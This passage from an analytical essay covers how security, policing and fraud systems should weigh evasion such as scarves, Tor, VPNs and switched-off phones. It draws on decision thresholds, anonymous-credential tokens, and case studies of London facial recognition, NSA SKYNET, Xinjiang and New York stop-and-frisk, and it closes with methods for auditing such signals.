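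Suppose stopping a wanted person does 50 times as much good as stopping an innocent person does harm, so *C* = 1 and *B* = 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The London pedestrian with the scarf had a 0.5% chance of being wanted, so the officer should not stop her. Letting her pass gives up an expected benefit of 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, while stopping her does an expected harm of 0.995 × 1 = 0.995, about four times as much.

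A cheaper step may still be worthwhile. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, adds the option of testing a patient before deciding on treatment. The officer's equivalent might be to compare the pedestrian's eyes, hair and build with photographs of the few people the police most expect in the area, without approaching her. If this picks out a share *s* of wanted people and wrongly picks out a share *f* of everyone else, and each look costs *T*, the expected cost of looking first is

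*p*(1 − *s*)*B* + (1 − *p*)*fC* + *T*.

The first term covers wanted people the officer misses, and the second covers innocent people he stops by mistake. Suppose *s* is 60%, *f* is 2% and *T* is 0.05.

| Choice | Expected cost on a mild day (*p* = 0.5%) | Expected cost on a cold day (*p* = 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let her pass | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Look first, and stop her only if she resembles a photograph | 0.17 | 0.08 |
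| Stop her at once | 0.995 | 1.00 |

On a mild day, the officer should look at a woman wearing a scarf before deciding whether to stop her. If she resembles one of the photographs, the chance that she is wanted rises to about 13%, well above the threshold for a stop. On a cold day, so many innocent people wear scarves that even looking isn't worth the effort.

These results depend heavily on *B*, and an operator who wants to act will be tempted to exaggerate it. At *B* = 5,000, the threshold falls just below 0.02%, which is the chance that a random passer-by is wanted, so the police could justify stopping everybody on the street. An operator can test its figures by asking whether they would justify the same response to people who showed no sign of evasion. *B* measures what the response achieves, not how terrible the threat is. If a guard's questions would not stop a bomber, *B* is small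 no matter how many people the bomb would kill.

The estimate of *C* should include the effect on people who give up a lawful protection because they fear the response. Even with that effect included, passing the threshold doesn't make a response lawful or fair. The officer still needs legal grounds for a stop, and a penalty for opting out may still break a rule against retaliation.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

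Websites can often ask Tor users for proof that doesn't identify them. One system for doing this, Privacy Pass, was first meant to limit abusive traffic from services such as Tor, according to *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024).

When a visitor opens a page, the site requests a token from her browser, signed by an issuer that the site trusts. If the browser has none, it contacts an attester, a service that checks something about her, such as whether she can solve a CAPTCHA or whether her device is genuine. The issuer then signs a token without seeing it. Her browser sends the token to the site, which checks that the signature is valid and that the token hasn't been used before. This confirms that someone passed the check, but the site and the issuer can't identify her from the token itself, even if they compare records.

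A blind signature lets the issuer sign something it hasn't seen. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the token as a random number and the issuer's signature on it. In a toy version, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again, which should give back the original number.

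1. The browser picks 4 as the token's number and 2 as a secret disguise. It multiplies 4 by 2³ and sends the issuer 32.
2. The issuer signs 32. The result happens to be 32 again.
3. The browser divides this by 2 and gets 16, which is a valid signature on 4, because 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4.

The issuer has seen only 32, which could have come from a different number with a different disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret power.

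Anonymous credentials let a person prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without showing her name or date of birth. She keeps a signed credential on her phone and uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the site that the credential supports her claim without revealing anything else in it. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, say that a private system must also keep the issuer from learning where she uses the credential and keep sites from recognising her by her proofs.

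Not every system that proves a single fact meets that standard. Some instead issue a batch of single-use vouchers, and Lueks and colleagues warn that the issuer can still recognise where someone uses them. In April 2026, the European Commission described its age-verification app, which included zero-knowledge proofs, as technically ready. But Biometric Update reported that the iPhone version did not have them yet. The digital rights group EDRi also objects in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the design doesn't require them.

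### What a token cannot prove

A token is only as reliable as the attester's check. Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web* that no Privacy Pass issuer vouches that a visitor is a person, only that someone or something solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. Puzzles are now a poor test because bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, according to Mozilla's *PACT*. Even perfect proof that a visitor is human would not reveal their motive, since people also steal passwords. Davidson and colleagues call this use of tokens a "low-quality" anti-fraud signal.

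Tokens are more useful for limiting volume. If each person can get only 100 tokens an hour, a spammer can't send thousands of requests an hour without finding more people or more devices. Much of the abuse websites see from Tor involves large volumes of traffic, so limiting volume may be enough. But people can give their tokens away or rent them out. Proofs of age have a similar weakness, since an adult can set up a phone and hand it to a child.

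A site also can't cancel a token once it has been issued. If it detects an attack, it can block that request, but the attacker can keep using their remaining tokens. PACT, a proposal Mozilla is developing with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others, would replace the tokens a site receives with a credential containing a hidden counter. A site could lower the counter after bad behaviour without learning its value or whose it is. Mozilla acknowledges many details still need work. None of these tools hides a visitor's network address, so someone who wants anonymity from the site still needs Tor.

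Before people can prove a fact about themselves anonymously, somebody usually has to verify it. *A-GE* (2026) notes that for age, this commonly means showing an identity document to the issuer. Homeless people and migrants are less likely to have one. Lueks and colleagues add that no technical barrier prevents a tool for checking age from also checking nationality or residence status. Device checks exclude different people. Mozilla objects that these checks let manufacturers decide which software is acceptable, so someone who installs an unusual operating system for privacy could lose access to much of the web.

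An optional proof may also become compulsory if nearly every visitor has a token, because a site may start to treat the few who don't as suspicious. An operator can prevent this by keeping another way in. PACT would let people without a suitable credential solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. Bots can use these options too, but a site can limit what new visitors may do until they have behaved well for a while.

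### Making the detector harder to evade

An operator can also retrain its software so that the evasion stops working. Albert and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that this is a political choice, because it strengthens whoever runs the system against everyone who resists it. Retraining seems neutral because it doesn't accuse anybody, but a government that trains its cameras to recognise masked faces can suppress a peaceful protest without deciding whether any particular protester is dangerous.

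Hardening a system can also hinder people who investigate it. One kind of attack reveals whether a given photograph was in a model's training data, which might help someone sue a face recognition company that used her picture. Another extracts information from a lender's model, and may be one of the few ways to find out whether the lender is using race or gender. Defences against these attacks protect private data but also shield companies from scrutiny. In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", but Albert and colleagues observe that it never specified whose attempts at deception it meant to prevent.

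The argument is strongest for a street camera run by a repressive state and much weaker for a bank login. Hardening can also help innocent people. If a passport gate can recognise travellers in glasses or headscarves, fewer of them have to wait for an officer. An operator should therefore ask who evades the system now, and what would happen to them if they no longer could.

Albert and colleagues propose four safeguards, which they borrow from efforts to keep commercial spyware away from governments that use it against activists:

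- Companies that sell machine-learning systems should commit to the United Nations principles on business and human rights.
- They should follow industry-wide standards on transparency and on checking for human rights risks. They should refuse customers with poor human rights records, and should not help anyone harden a system where doing so would endanger people's rights.
- They should design products that are difficult to abuse, for example by logging how customers use them and what attacks occur, or by disabling a tool when it detects misuse.
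- Engineers should ask how customers will use the products they secure.

The second safeguard is the most direct, since it would stop a company from helping a police force identify masked protesters. But it would be hard to apply to a general improvement that reaches every customer in the same update. The third could backfire, because a log of attacks on a street camera is also a record of people who tried to avoid it. To prevent that, the company would have to record the type of attack without keeping the faces, times and places.

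Albert and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures are enough, because these have had limited success in stopping authoritarian governments from abusing spyware. A company that refuses a sale may lose it to a less careful competitor. Export controls or conditions on public contracts would be harder to avoid, though they would do little about a government that builds its own software.

### A patterned hoodie in a shopping street

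A guard sees a woman in a hoodie with an adversarial print. She may be trying to evade the cameras, or she may just like the design. The earlier likelihood ratio of 0.1 for such clothing lowers the chance that she is wanted from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

A woman who wears a hoodie to evade cameras on a public street hasn't defeated a security control, because the street is open to everyone. Unless the police have banned concealment there, the law doesn't require her to be readable to a camera. Counting the hoodie against her would be unfair even if it were weak evidence of crime, since she would face the same questions every time she wore it.

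When a shopper deliberately evades a store's cameras, the right response is to do nothing. If the cameras are there to count shoppers, the operator can accept a slightly low total or put a counter in a doorway. A guard should respond only to something else she does, such as walking into a staff-only stockroom.

### A bank login through Tor

A customer logs in to her bank through Tor with the right password. She almost certainly chose to hide her location, since people rarely use Tor by accident. If one login in 5,000 comes from a thief with a stolen password, and thieves are 50 times as likely as customers to use Tor, about 1% of Tor logins come from thieves.

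The bank's security control is the login, and she hasn't defeated it. The bank has to know who its customers are, but it can establish that without knowing where they are. The statistic is relevant to a serious harm to someone else, so the bank may fairly use it to decide how much proof to ask for.

Suppose a thief who gets in steals £1,000 on average, and a lockout costs an honest customer £20 in time and trouble. The bank should then refuse a login only if the chance that it comes from a thief is above 20/1,020, or about 2%. The Tor login is below that, so the bank should not refuse it. Asking for a security key, a small device that proves the user is the account holder, might cost an honest customer only 50p in trouble and stop 99% of thieves. This would save £990 per thief on average, so the threshold for asking is about 0.05%. The bank should therefore ask for the key on a Tor login,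 which is well above that threshold, but not on an ordinary login, where the chance is 0.02%.

If she has the key, the chance that she is a thief falls to about 1 in 10,000, which is half the chance for an ordinary customer who has only a password. The bank should then treat her like any other customer and not add a permanent mark to her file. If she has lost the key, the bank should let her prove her identity by telephone or at a branch.

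The bank could also limit login attempts through Tor to stop thieves from guessing passwords, but Cloudflare notes that login limits inconvenience people who aren't attacking anything. Tokens could help by letting the bank limit each visitor's attempts separately. They could not replace the security key, because they don't show whether the visitor owns the account.

### An employee who disables logging

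A monitoring system reports that an administrator's account has switched off the audit log on a customer database. If the security team finds no innocent cause, somebody probably switched it off deliberately, though that person may have been an intruder using the administrator's account.

If this is as strong a signal as the erased log in the earlier risk score, the odds of an intruder are about 1 to 10, a chance of roughly 9%. The act also defeated a control that protects other people, so the bank may fairly treat it as suspicious.

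The team should turn the log back on immediately and save any surviving records. This wouldn't harm an innocent employee, so it doesn't require a particular level of suspicion. Suspending the account's access for a day might do an innocent employee a twentieth of the harm it would prevent if there were an intruder. Suspension is then justified if the probability of an intruder is above about 5%, as it is here. The team should phone the employee to explain, because an intruder may be reading her email.

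If wrongly dismissing her would be as bad as failing to dismiss a guilty employee, the threshold for dismissal is a 50% probability of guilt, and the evidence is far short of that. An investigator who doesn't work with her should hear her account first. She might say that she switched off the log because she believed the bank was using it to spy on union members. That would be a serious complaint, and the bank should investigate it separately. If that was her reason, she was protesting rather than stealing, but she still left customers unprotected when she could have complained another way.

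### What to tell a reviewer

Several of these responses depend on a human reviewer, and a badly written flag can mislead them. "Evasion detected: high risk" gives the reviewer a conclusion instead of evidence. A better flag for a pedestrian on a cold day is: "An officer saw a woman pull a scarf over her nose near the camera at 14:10. The temperature was 2°C. There are no other alerts. About 1 in 2,000 people flagged for this in such weather is wanted." This flag separates what the officer saw from what he inferred, and gives the reviewer an innocent explanation and the odds.

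The reviewer should also see any evidence in the person's favour, such as an approved change or years of ordinary logins. Words like "attacker" and "evader" should not appear unless someone has established the facts, and a legal opt-out should not appear as a warning. If the file contains other evidence, the reviewer can judge it before seeing the flag, so that the suspicion is less likely to affect that judgment.

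A reviewer needs to know the threshold too, but that may not be enough. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia, and told them when treatment was justified. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. But a model that combined calculation with regret fit their choices better than one based on calculation alone. The sample was small and the patients were fictional, but a security reviewer probably feels similar pressure. If managers blame her for every missed threat and never for stopping an innocent person, she will act on suspicions with a probability well below 2%.

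Managers can reduce that pressure by writing down the threshold and supporting reviewers who followed it, even when someone they cleared turns out to be dangerous. Reviewers should be able to close a case without marking the person's file, and should record the reason separately so auditors can check it.

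## How systems have misread evasion, and how to audit for it

Staff may treat evasion unfairly despite a written rule, because the people who brief them can change what the rule means. This happened in London between 2016 and 2019, when the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on the public in ten deployments. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six. Fussey and Murray sat in the control rooms, attended the briefings and talked to officers on the street. The force saw a draft of the report and chose not to reply.

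### The London trials

The police put up signs so that people could decide whether to walk past the cameras. In most places, a pedestrian had only a few seconds between reaching a sign and entering the cameras' view. One morning in Soho, the cameras had already filmed people by the time they reached the sign. In Romford, people could avoid the cameras by crossing the street, but in Stratford they had to walk for an extra 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station. The only way to refuse there without the detour or the fare was to cover one's face, which looks more suspicious than taking another route.

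At a Stratford briefing in July 2018, officers heard that turning round was "not an indicator of suspicion" in itself, because people have a right to privacy. But the briefing also presented people who turned round as evidence that the cameras worked as a "crime disruption strategy". These statements conflict, since turning round can show that the cameras disrupted a crime only if the person was going to commit one. The second statement also makes the cameras look successful whatever people do, because they scan anyone who walks past and are credited with disrupting a crime when someone turns back.

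Before the Soho deployments that December, the police told officers to consider stopping anyone who intentionally avoided the cameras. The force later said its officers had stopped nobody for this. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch disputes that. She told the researchers that a young man was late for work because officers checked his identity after he pulled a scarf over his face in the cold.

In Romford in early 2019, the briefing no longer mentioned intention and put more weight on officers' discretion. Officers also regularly used handheld devices that could photograph someone and compare the picture with the watchlist. An officer could therefore stop a person who had avoided a face scan and scan her face anyway.

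The police made eight arrests during the first Romford deployment, on 31 January 2019.

| What led to the arrest | People | Reason for arrest |
|---|---|---|
| An alert from the cameras | 2 | A match to the watchlist that officers found credible |
| Hiding their face with a hood while passing the cameras | 1 | Wanted for a serious offence |
| Passing the signs, then running down a side street | 2 | Drug offences |
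| Avoiding the camera van | 1 | Drug offences |
| Shop guards caught them nearby | 2 | Alleged shoplifting |

The table cannot show how often officers were justified in stopping someone for avoiding the cameras, because it leaves out anyone they stopped for that reason and then released. Four of the eight had avoided the cameras. The person in the hood is the best support for treating avoidance as suspicious, because the cameras might well have missed someone wanted for a serious offence. The other three were not on the watchlist, and two of them ran, which is stronger evidence than covering up.

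Fussey and Murray point out that the police reported no stops of this kind in Leicester Square, one of London's busiest places, just before Christmas, but made four such arrests in a much quieter town centre. The difference probably reflects how officers used their discretion more than where criminals were. The Romford deployment ended early, at about 4:30 pm, because too many officers were busy with the arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

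### The £90 fine

Officers also stopped a man in Romford who had covered his face with his hat and jacket. Thompson (2019), in *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*, reports that someone down the road had told the man about the cameras. The police said he "became aggressive and made threats towards officers" after they stopped him, and they fined him £90 for disorder. The man told the BBC that he didn't want his face shown on anything and that covering it was his own business.

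The police are right that they fined the man for what he did after the stop. But they stopped him because they found his behaviour suspicious, and all he had done was cover his face. Fussey and Murray watched unreleased footage of an escalating confrontation. Early on, an officer photographed the man with a handheld device, with no sign that he had agreed, and the device found no match. An auditor who counted this fine as a success for stopping people who cover their faces would be crediting face covering as a signal for an offence that began only after officers had acted on it.

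### Alerts then and now

The software itself was often wrong in these trials. Of the 42 alerts that the researchers analysed, officers dismissed 16 and tried to act on 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. The software had correctly identified eight of those 22 and misidentified the other 14, so only 19% of the 42 alerts proved correct.

Human review protects people only if reviewers sometimes reject the software's alerts, and officers were slow to do so. At the two Stratford deployments, they accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment the researchers watched.

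The software is much better than it was. The Star reports only ten false alerts among the 3 million faces that London police scanned in the year to September 2025, and about 2,500 arrests of wanted people since the start of 2024. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

These figures count only the software's mistakes. If an officer stops a woman because she pulled up her scarf, the stop isn't among the ten errors, even if the officer was wrong, because there was no alert. Big Brother Watch says that British police are still grabbing people who cover their faces near the cameras and demanding their details. It gives no dates, places or numbers, and it campaigns against the technology. Neither the College of Policing's guidance nor the ruling in *Thompson and Carlo* settled whether officers may stop people for covering up. The police could resolve the factual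 dispute, though, by publishing a count of these stops.

### Switched-off phones in Pakistan

SKYNET, the NSA program for finding terrorist couriers, used evasion as one of several signs. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked NSA slides, describes how analysts looked for phones with particular travel patterns, such as regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore. They then looked for further signs, including "Excessive SIM or Handset swapping" and "Frequent Detach/Power-down". Combining these signs with travel was more sensible than relying on them alone, but people also change SIM cards to get cheaper calls and switch off phones they can't easily charge.

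The Intercept also published slides from June 2012 about a machine-learning model for the same task. The NSA had only seven known courier phones to learn from. Its engineers set aside one phone at a time, trained the model on the others, and tested whether it could pick out the excluded phone from among 100,000 random ones. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

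That rate sounds low, but the agency was searching about 55 million phone identifiers:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000.

Suppose 1,000 of the identifiers belonged to couriers. The model would find 500 of them and flag about 99,000 others, so only about 0.5% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. The engineers then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008%. There would still be about 4,400 false alarms, and about 10% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. Both miss rates could also easily be far off, because they were estimated from so few known couriers.

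The engineers also measured success by how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring. It was monitoring 21 of the top 500, which the engineers took as a sign that they were "on the right track". Among the top 100 it was monitoring six, about 46 times as many as a random choice would have produced. This shows that high scores were correlated with the agency's existing suspicions, but not that those suspicions were correct.

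Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was a phone the NSA linked to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide lists his number in a US terrorism database, so the agency may have considered his score a success. Zaidan has denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel to them, and may change phones to protect his sources.

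The Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary that links these scores to deadly strikes. The slides don't support a claim that strong. They describe the results as preliminary, include a human analyst who reviews the travel reports, and don't show what happened to anyone with a high score. They also don't give separate results for switched-off phones or swapped SIM cards, so readers can't tell whether counting evasion made the program more accurate.

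### Encrypted messages

The NSA has also had a special rule for messages it can't read. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) covers communications the agency collected under section 702, a law that let it target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. The agency can also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those foreigners. It may normally keep such messages for up to five years after the authorisation for collecting them expires. But it may keep anything that "reasonably appears to be encrypted or to contain secret meaning" for as long as the material is useful for codebreaking. Decrypting a message starts a new five-year period.

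The rule exists because an analyst can't judge whether a message matters before reading it, and it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. But the agency may get more time to examine an American's message if it is encrypted. Many popular messaging apps now encrypt by default, so the exception could cover a great many people who never decided to hide anything.

The same document tells staff to presume that someone whose location they don't know is not an American, unless there is reason to believe otherwise. A person who hides her location may therefore lose protections that the rules give Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that the court approved the amended 2024 procedures that September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), section 702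 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court authorisations remain in force until they expire. Lawmakers have said the court issued the latest authorisation in March 2026, for one year.

### Going "off-grid" in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used evasion far more directly. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data about residents and sent officials instructions on whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses the phone app that delivered these instructions. The group obtained a copy of the app and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it.

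The app sent an official to investigate when someone's phone, identity card or vehicle went "off-grid", meaning the platform had lost track of it. For a missing car, the official chose an explanation, such as a repair or a sale, from a menu and recorded whether the case needed further investigation. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including VPNs and WhatsApp, and prompted officials to look out for people who often avoided using their front door.

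The menu allowed for innocent explanations, but much of the platform seemed to use simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. Such a rule doesn't account for how many people borrow cars. Human Rights Watch couldn't log in to the app or examine the central system, which may have made more complex calculations.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture who were detained after the platform apparently flagged them. The reasons for detention included "switching off their phone repeatedly". Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detainees, and didn't allege that any of those people had committed or planned violence. They sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him.

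China's foreign ministry said the report was "not worth refuting", according to Rappler. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, which is evidence that the list is authentic. But the list includes only people whom officials detained, so it can't show what proportion of people who switched off their phones were sent to a camp.

Human review gave little protection. An official told Human Rights Watch that quotas had led colleagues to arrest people at random. Later, staff had so many flags to check that they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, the official would ask whether the villager had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere, and a yes closed the case. This probably spared some people, but the outcome depended on how tired the officials were and what their superiors wanted, rather than on what the villager had done.

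Investigations could also cause the behaviour that the platform treated as suspicious. Police phoned a woman whose daughter lived abroad and accused her of lying about how long she'd had her number. Frightened, she accidentally cut off the call, then bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the SIM card and using it to call her daughter.

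An audit might not have helped these people, because a government that wants to control a whole population may not regard detaining someone for switching off a phone as a mistake. Human Rights Watch concludes that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism wasn't a central goal of the platform.

### "Furtive movements" in New York

New York's police treated evasion as a threat even without software. In 2011 they stopped people about 685,000 times, and in more than half of those stops officers ticked "furtive movements" as a reason on the form they filled out. Of all the stops, 88% ended without an arrest or a summons.

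The label can cover almost any attempt to avoid attention. In a later court case, one officer said it might include changing direction or walking in a certain way. One of Joh's privacy protesters is a teenager in Brownsville, Brooklyn, who always avoids the police, whatever he is doing. He would have good reason to. Joh cites a newspaper investigation that found 52,000 stops within a few blocks there over four years.

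The 88% alone doesn't prove that the stops were unreasonable. Many people would think the stops worthwhile if the other 12% had all been committing serious crimes. But the 12% includes people who received a summons for something minor, and it doesn't show how useful furtive movements were as a sign of crime.

In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk practices violated the Constitution. An expert in the case analyzed the forms officers filled out after stops and found that stops were less likely to lead to an arrest when officers had ticked "furtive movements" than when they hadn't. This suggests that the sign was nearly useless, though officers may have ticked that box mostly when they had no better reason for a stop. An auditor has to separate those two explanations.

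### The mistakes they share

The consequences in these cases ranged from a check on a London street to detention in a camp, but the reasoning went wrong in similar ways. Labels such as "furtive", "off-grid" and "avoiding the cameras" were broad enough to cover innocent behaviour, and they described an observation as if it revealed a motive.

Nobody seems to have counted how many innocent people took the same evasive steps. The police in Romford, for example, could count arrests but not the people who had crossed the street because they disliked cameras.

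The operators also chose measures of success so easy to meet that a useless signal could look effective for years. The NSA checked its model against people it already suspected. In London, the police could credit a drug arrest to the search for wanted people, or treat a pedestrian who walked away as a prevented crime.

### Record evasion separately

An audit starts with a record of every time evasion led someone to act. If a guard records only "suspicious behaviour", an auditor can't tell a woman with a scarf from a man trying car doors. The record should describe the act, list any other reasons for suspicion, and state whether staff would have acted without the evasion. Staff should fill it in before they know the result, because a guard who has just found a stolen phone will remember the reasons for acting as stronger than they were.

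The record must include checks that found nothing. When a check finds an offence, the record must show whether it was the one the operator was looking for, and should also show whether it existed before the check or arose during it. In Romford, these distinctions would have put the person wanted for a serious offence, the drug arrests and the £90 fine in three different categories.

Auditors need to see the operator's briefings as well as the results. The London software did not change when the police reinterpreted turning round as crime disruption, so an auditor who examined only the software would have missed the new interpretation. The operator should keep dated copies of its briefings and compare results between teams and places to find differences like the one between Soho and Romford.

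The operator should remove names from these records once a case is closed and any deadline for complaints has passed, so that the records don't become a list of people who value their privacy.

### Compare hit rates

The next step is to compare hit rates with and without the evasion signal. The hit rate is the share of checks that find what the operator was looking for. Suppose the benefits agency carries out 12,000 reviews in a year. It reviews every claim that shares a bank account with other claims, some claims whose only warning sign is a VPN, and a random sample of claims with neither sign.

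| Claims | Reviewed | Fraudulent | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bank account, no VPN | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Shared bank account and VPN | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| VPN only | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Neither sign | 4,500 | 18 | 0.4% |

If the agency compared all VPN users with everyone else, it would find a hit rate of 3.5% for VPN users and 6.4% for the others, and might conclude that VPN users are less likely to be fraudsters. That would be wrong, because the other group contains most of the claims with shared bank accounts. The New York figures may have the same problem. Comparing claims with the same other evidence gives a better answer. Fraud is more than four times as likely with a VPN when there is no other sign of it, but no more likely when the agency already knows about a shared bank account.

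The agency should therefore stop adding points for a VPN when a claim also has a shared account. Whether to keep reviewing claims whose only signal is a VPN depends on what else its staff could do. Those 5,000 reviews found about 70 more frauds than the same number of random reviews would have, but reviews based on a better signal might find several hundred.

### The outcome test and its flaw

Hit rates can also show whether an operator holds evaders to a harsher standard. The economist Gary Becker suggested this kind of outcome test for lending. If a bank demands more from black applicants than from white ones, the black applicants it accepts should repay their loans more often. Similarly, if guards check people who evade cameras on weaker evidence than they require for anyone else, those checks should succeed less often.

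The test has a well-known flaw called infra-marginality. An unfair standard affects the borderline cases, but a hit rate is an average over everyone the guards check. Suppose they check anybody with at least a 10% chance of carrying stolen goods. They check 100 evaders, each with a 12% chance. They also check 100 other people. Half of these have a 12% chance, and the other half have a 60% chance because a shop assistant saw them take something. The hit rates are 12% for the evaders and 36% for the others. The guards look unfair to evaders under this test, although they used the same threshold for everyone.

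The test can also miss unfairness. Suppose the guards lower their threshold to 5% for evaders only. They check 90 evaders with a 5% chance and 10 with a 75% chance, which gives a hit rate of 12%. If everyone else they check has a 12% chance, the two hit rates are equal and the guards look fair.

In 2017, Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed a statistical method that tries to estimate the thresholds themselves, and applied it to traffic stops in North Carolina. The method is an improvement, but it relies on assumptions about how risk is spread within each group. An operator that controls its own software can instead run an experiment by hiding the evasion flag from reviewers in a random half of cases, giving both halves the same number of reviews, and comparing the results.

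Suppose the agency does this with 6,000 reviews in each half, and finds 300 frauds with the flag and 295 without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of 20 or 30, so the flag has made no detectable difference. The experiment tests whether seeing the flag helps reviewers catch fraud, but not whether they treat each VPN user fairly. The agency shouldn't run such an experiment on wiped audit logs, because ignoring one real intrusion could harm thousands of customers.

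### Check people nobody flagged

An audit that looks only at flagged cases can find false alarms but not missed threats. The random reviews in the agency's table found 18 missed frauds among 4,500 claims that had neither warning sign, a rate of 0.4%. More than a million such claims arrive each year, so at that rate the agency's two signals miss over 4,000 frauds annually.

Auditors need large samples to show that a threat is rare. If an auditor checks *n* random cases and finds no threats, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding no intruders in 3,000 random logins therefore suggests that intruders account for fewer than one in 1,000 logins. To show that the rate is below one in 5,000, the auditor would need to check 15,000 logins and find no intruders.

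A bank can do this quietly with its existing records, but the police can't stop 15,000 random pedestrians to test whether people who cover their faces are more likely to be wanted. They can, however, count how many people on a street cover their faces. Since nearly everyone there is innocent, this gives a good estimate of how common it is among innocent people, without identifying anyone. The police could estimate how common it is among wanted people from footage of those they later caught in some other way, such as through a tip from the public.

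### Break errors down by group

Two groups can have the same hit rate even when innocent people in one are much more likely to be stopped. Suppose guards stop 102 people from a group of 10,000 and 102 from a group of 1,000, and catch two thieves in each group. The hit rate is about 2% in both. But the guards wrongly stop about 1% of the innocent people in the larger group and about 10% in the smaller one, perhaps because many of its members cover their faces for religious or medical reasons.

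Besides the hit rate, the auditor should calculate the share of each group's innocent people who were stopped, and count repeat checks on the same people. The auditor should also break down missed threats by the victims' group, because a system that rarely catches people who abuse members of one group leaves that group less safe.

Collecting this information creates its own risk. An operator shouldn't demand to know the religion of everyone who wears a scarf. An anonymous survey or an observer's count of the kinds of face covering people wear may be enough. Figures for small groups will be uncertain, and the operator should publish that uncertainty instead of concluding that the system is fair because no one has proved otherwise. Complaints can fill some of the gaps, although people who have avoided a camera may not want to give their names to its owner.

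### Drop signals that add nothing

An operator should decide before the audit what result would make it drop the signal. Otherwise, staff who believe in the signal can explain away any result, by blaming a bad month or citing the one wanted person who wore a hood. The agency might decide to keep its VPN flag only if reviews of VPN users find fraud at least three times as often as random reviews do, and no other available signal finds more fraud for the same amount of review work. In the table, reviews found fraud 1.8% of the time for VPN users and 0.4% of the time for random checks, so the flag meets the first condition, but it may fail the second.

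If the signal fails the audit, the operator should remove it from the software, the briefings and any models trained on old decisions. A model trained on years of reviews of VPN users may keep giving them high scores after the agency deletes the rule, because most of the frauds those reviews found involved a VPN. The agency can check for this by scoring the same claim twice, once with a VPN and once without.

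A signal that passes still needs retesting later, because people change their behaviour when they learn about a rule. A year is a reasonable interval for a VPN flag. The police should repeat the count for covered faces when the weather changes.
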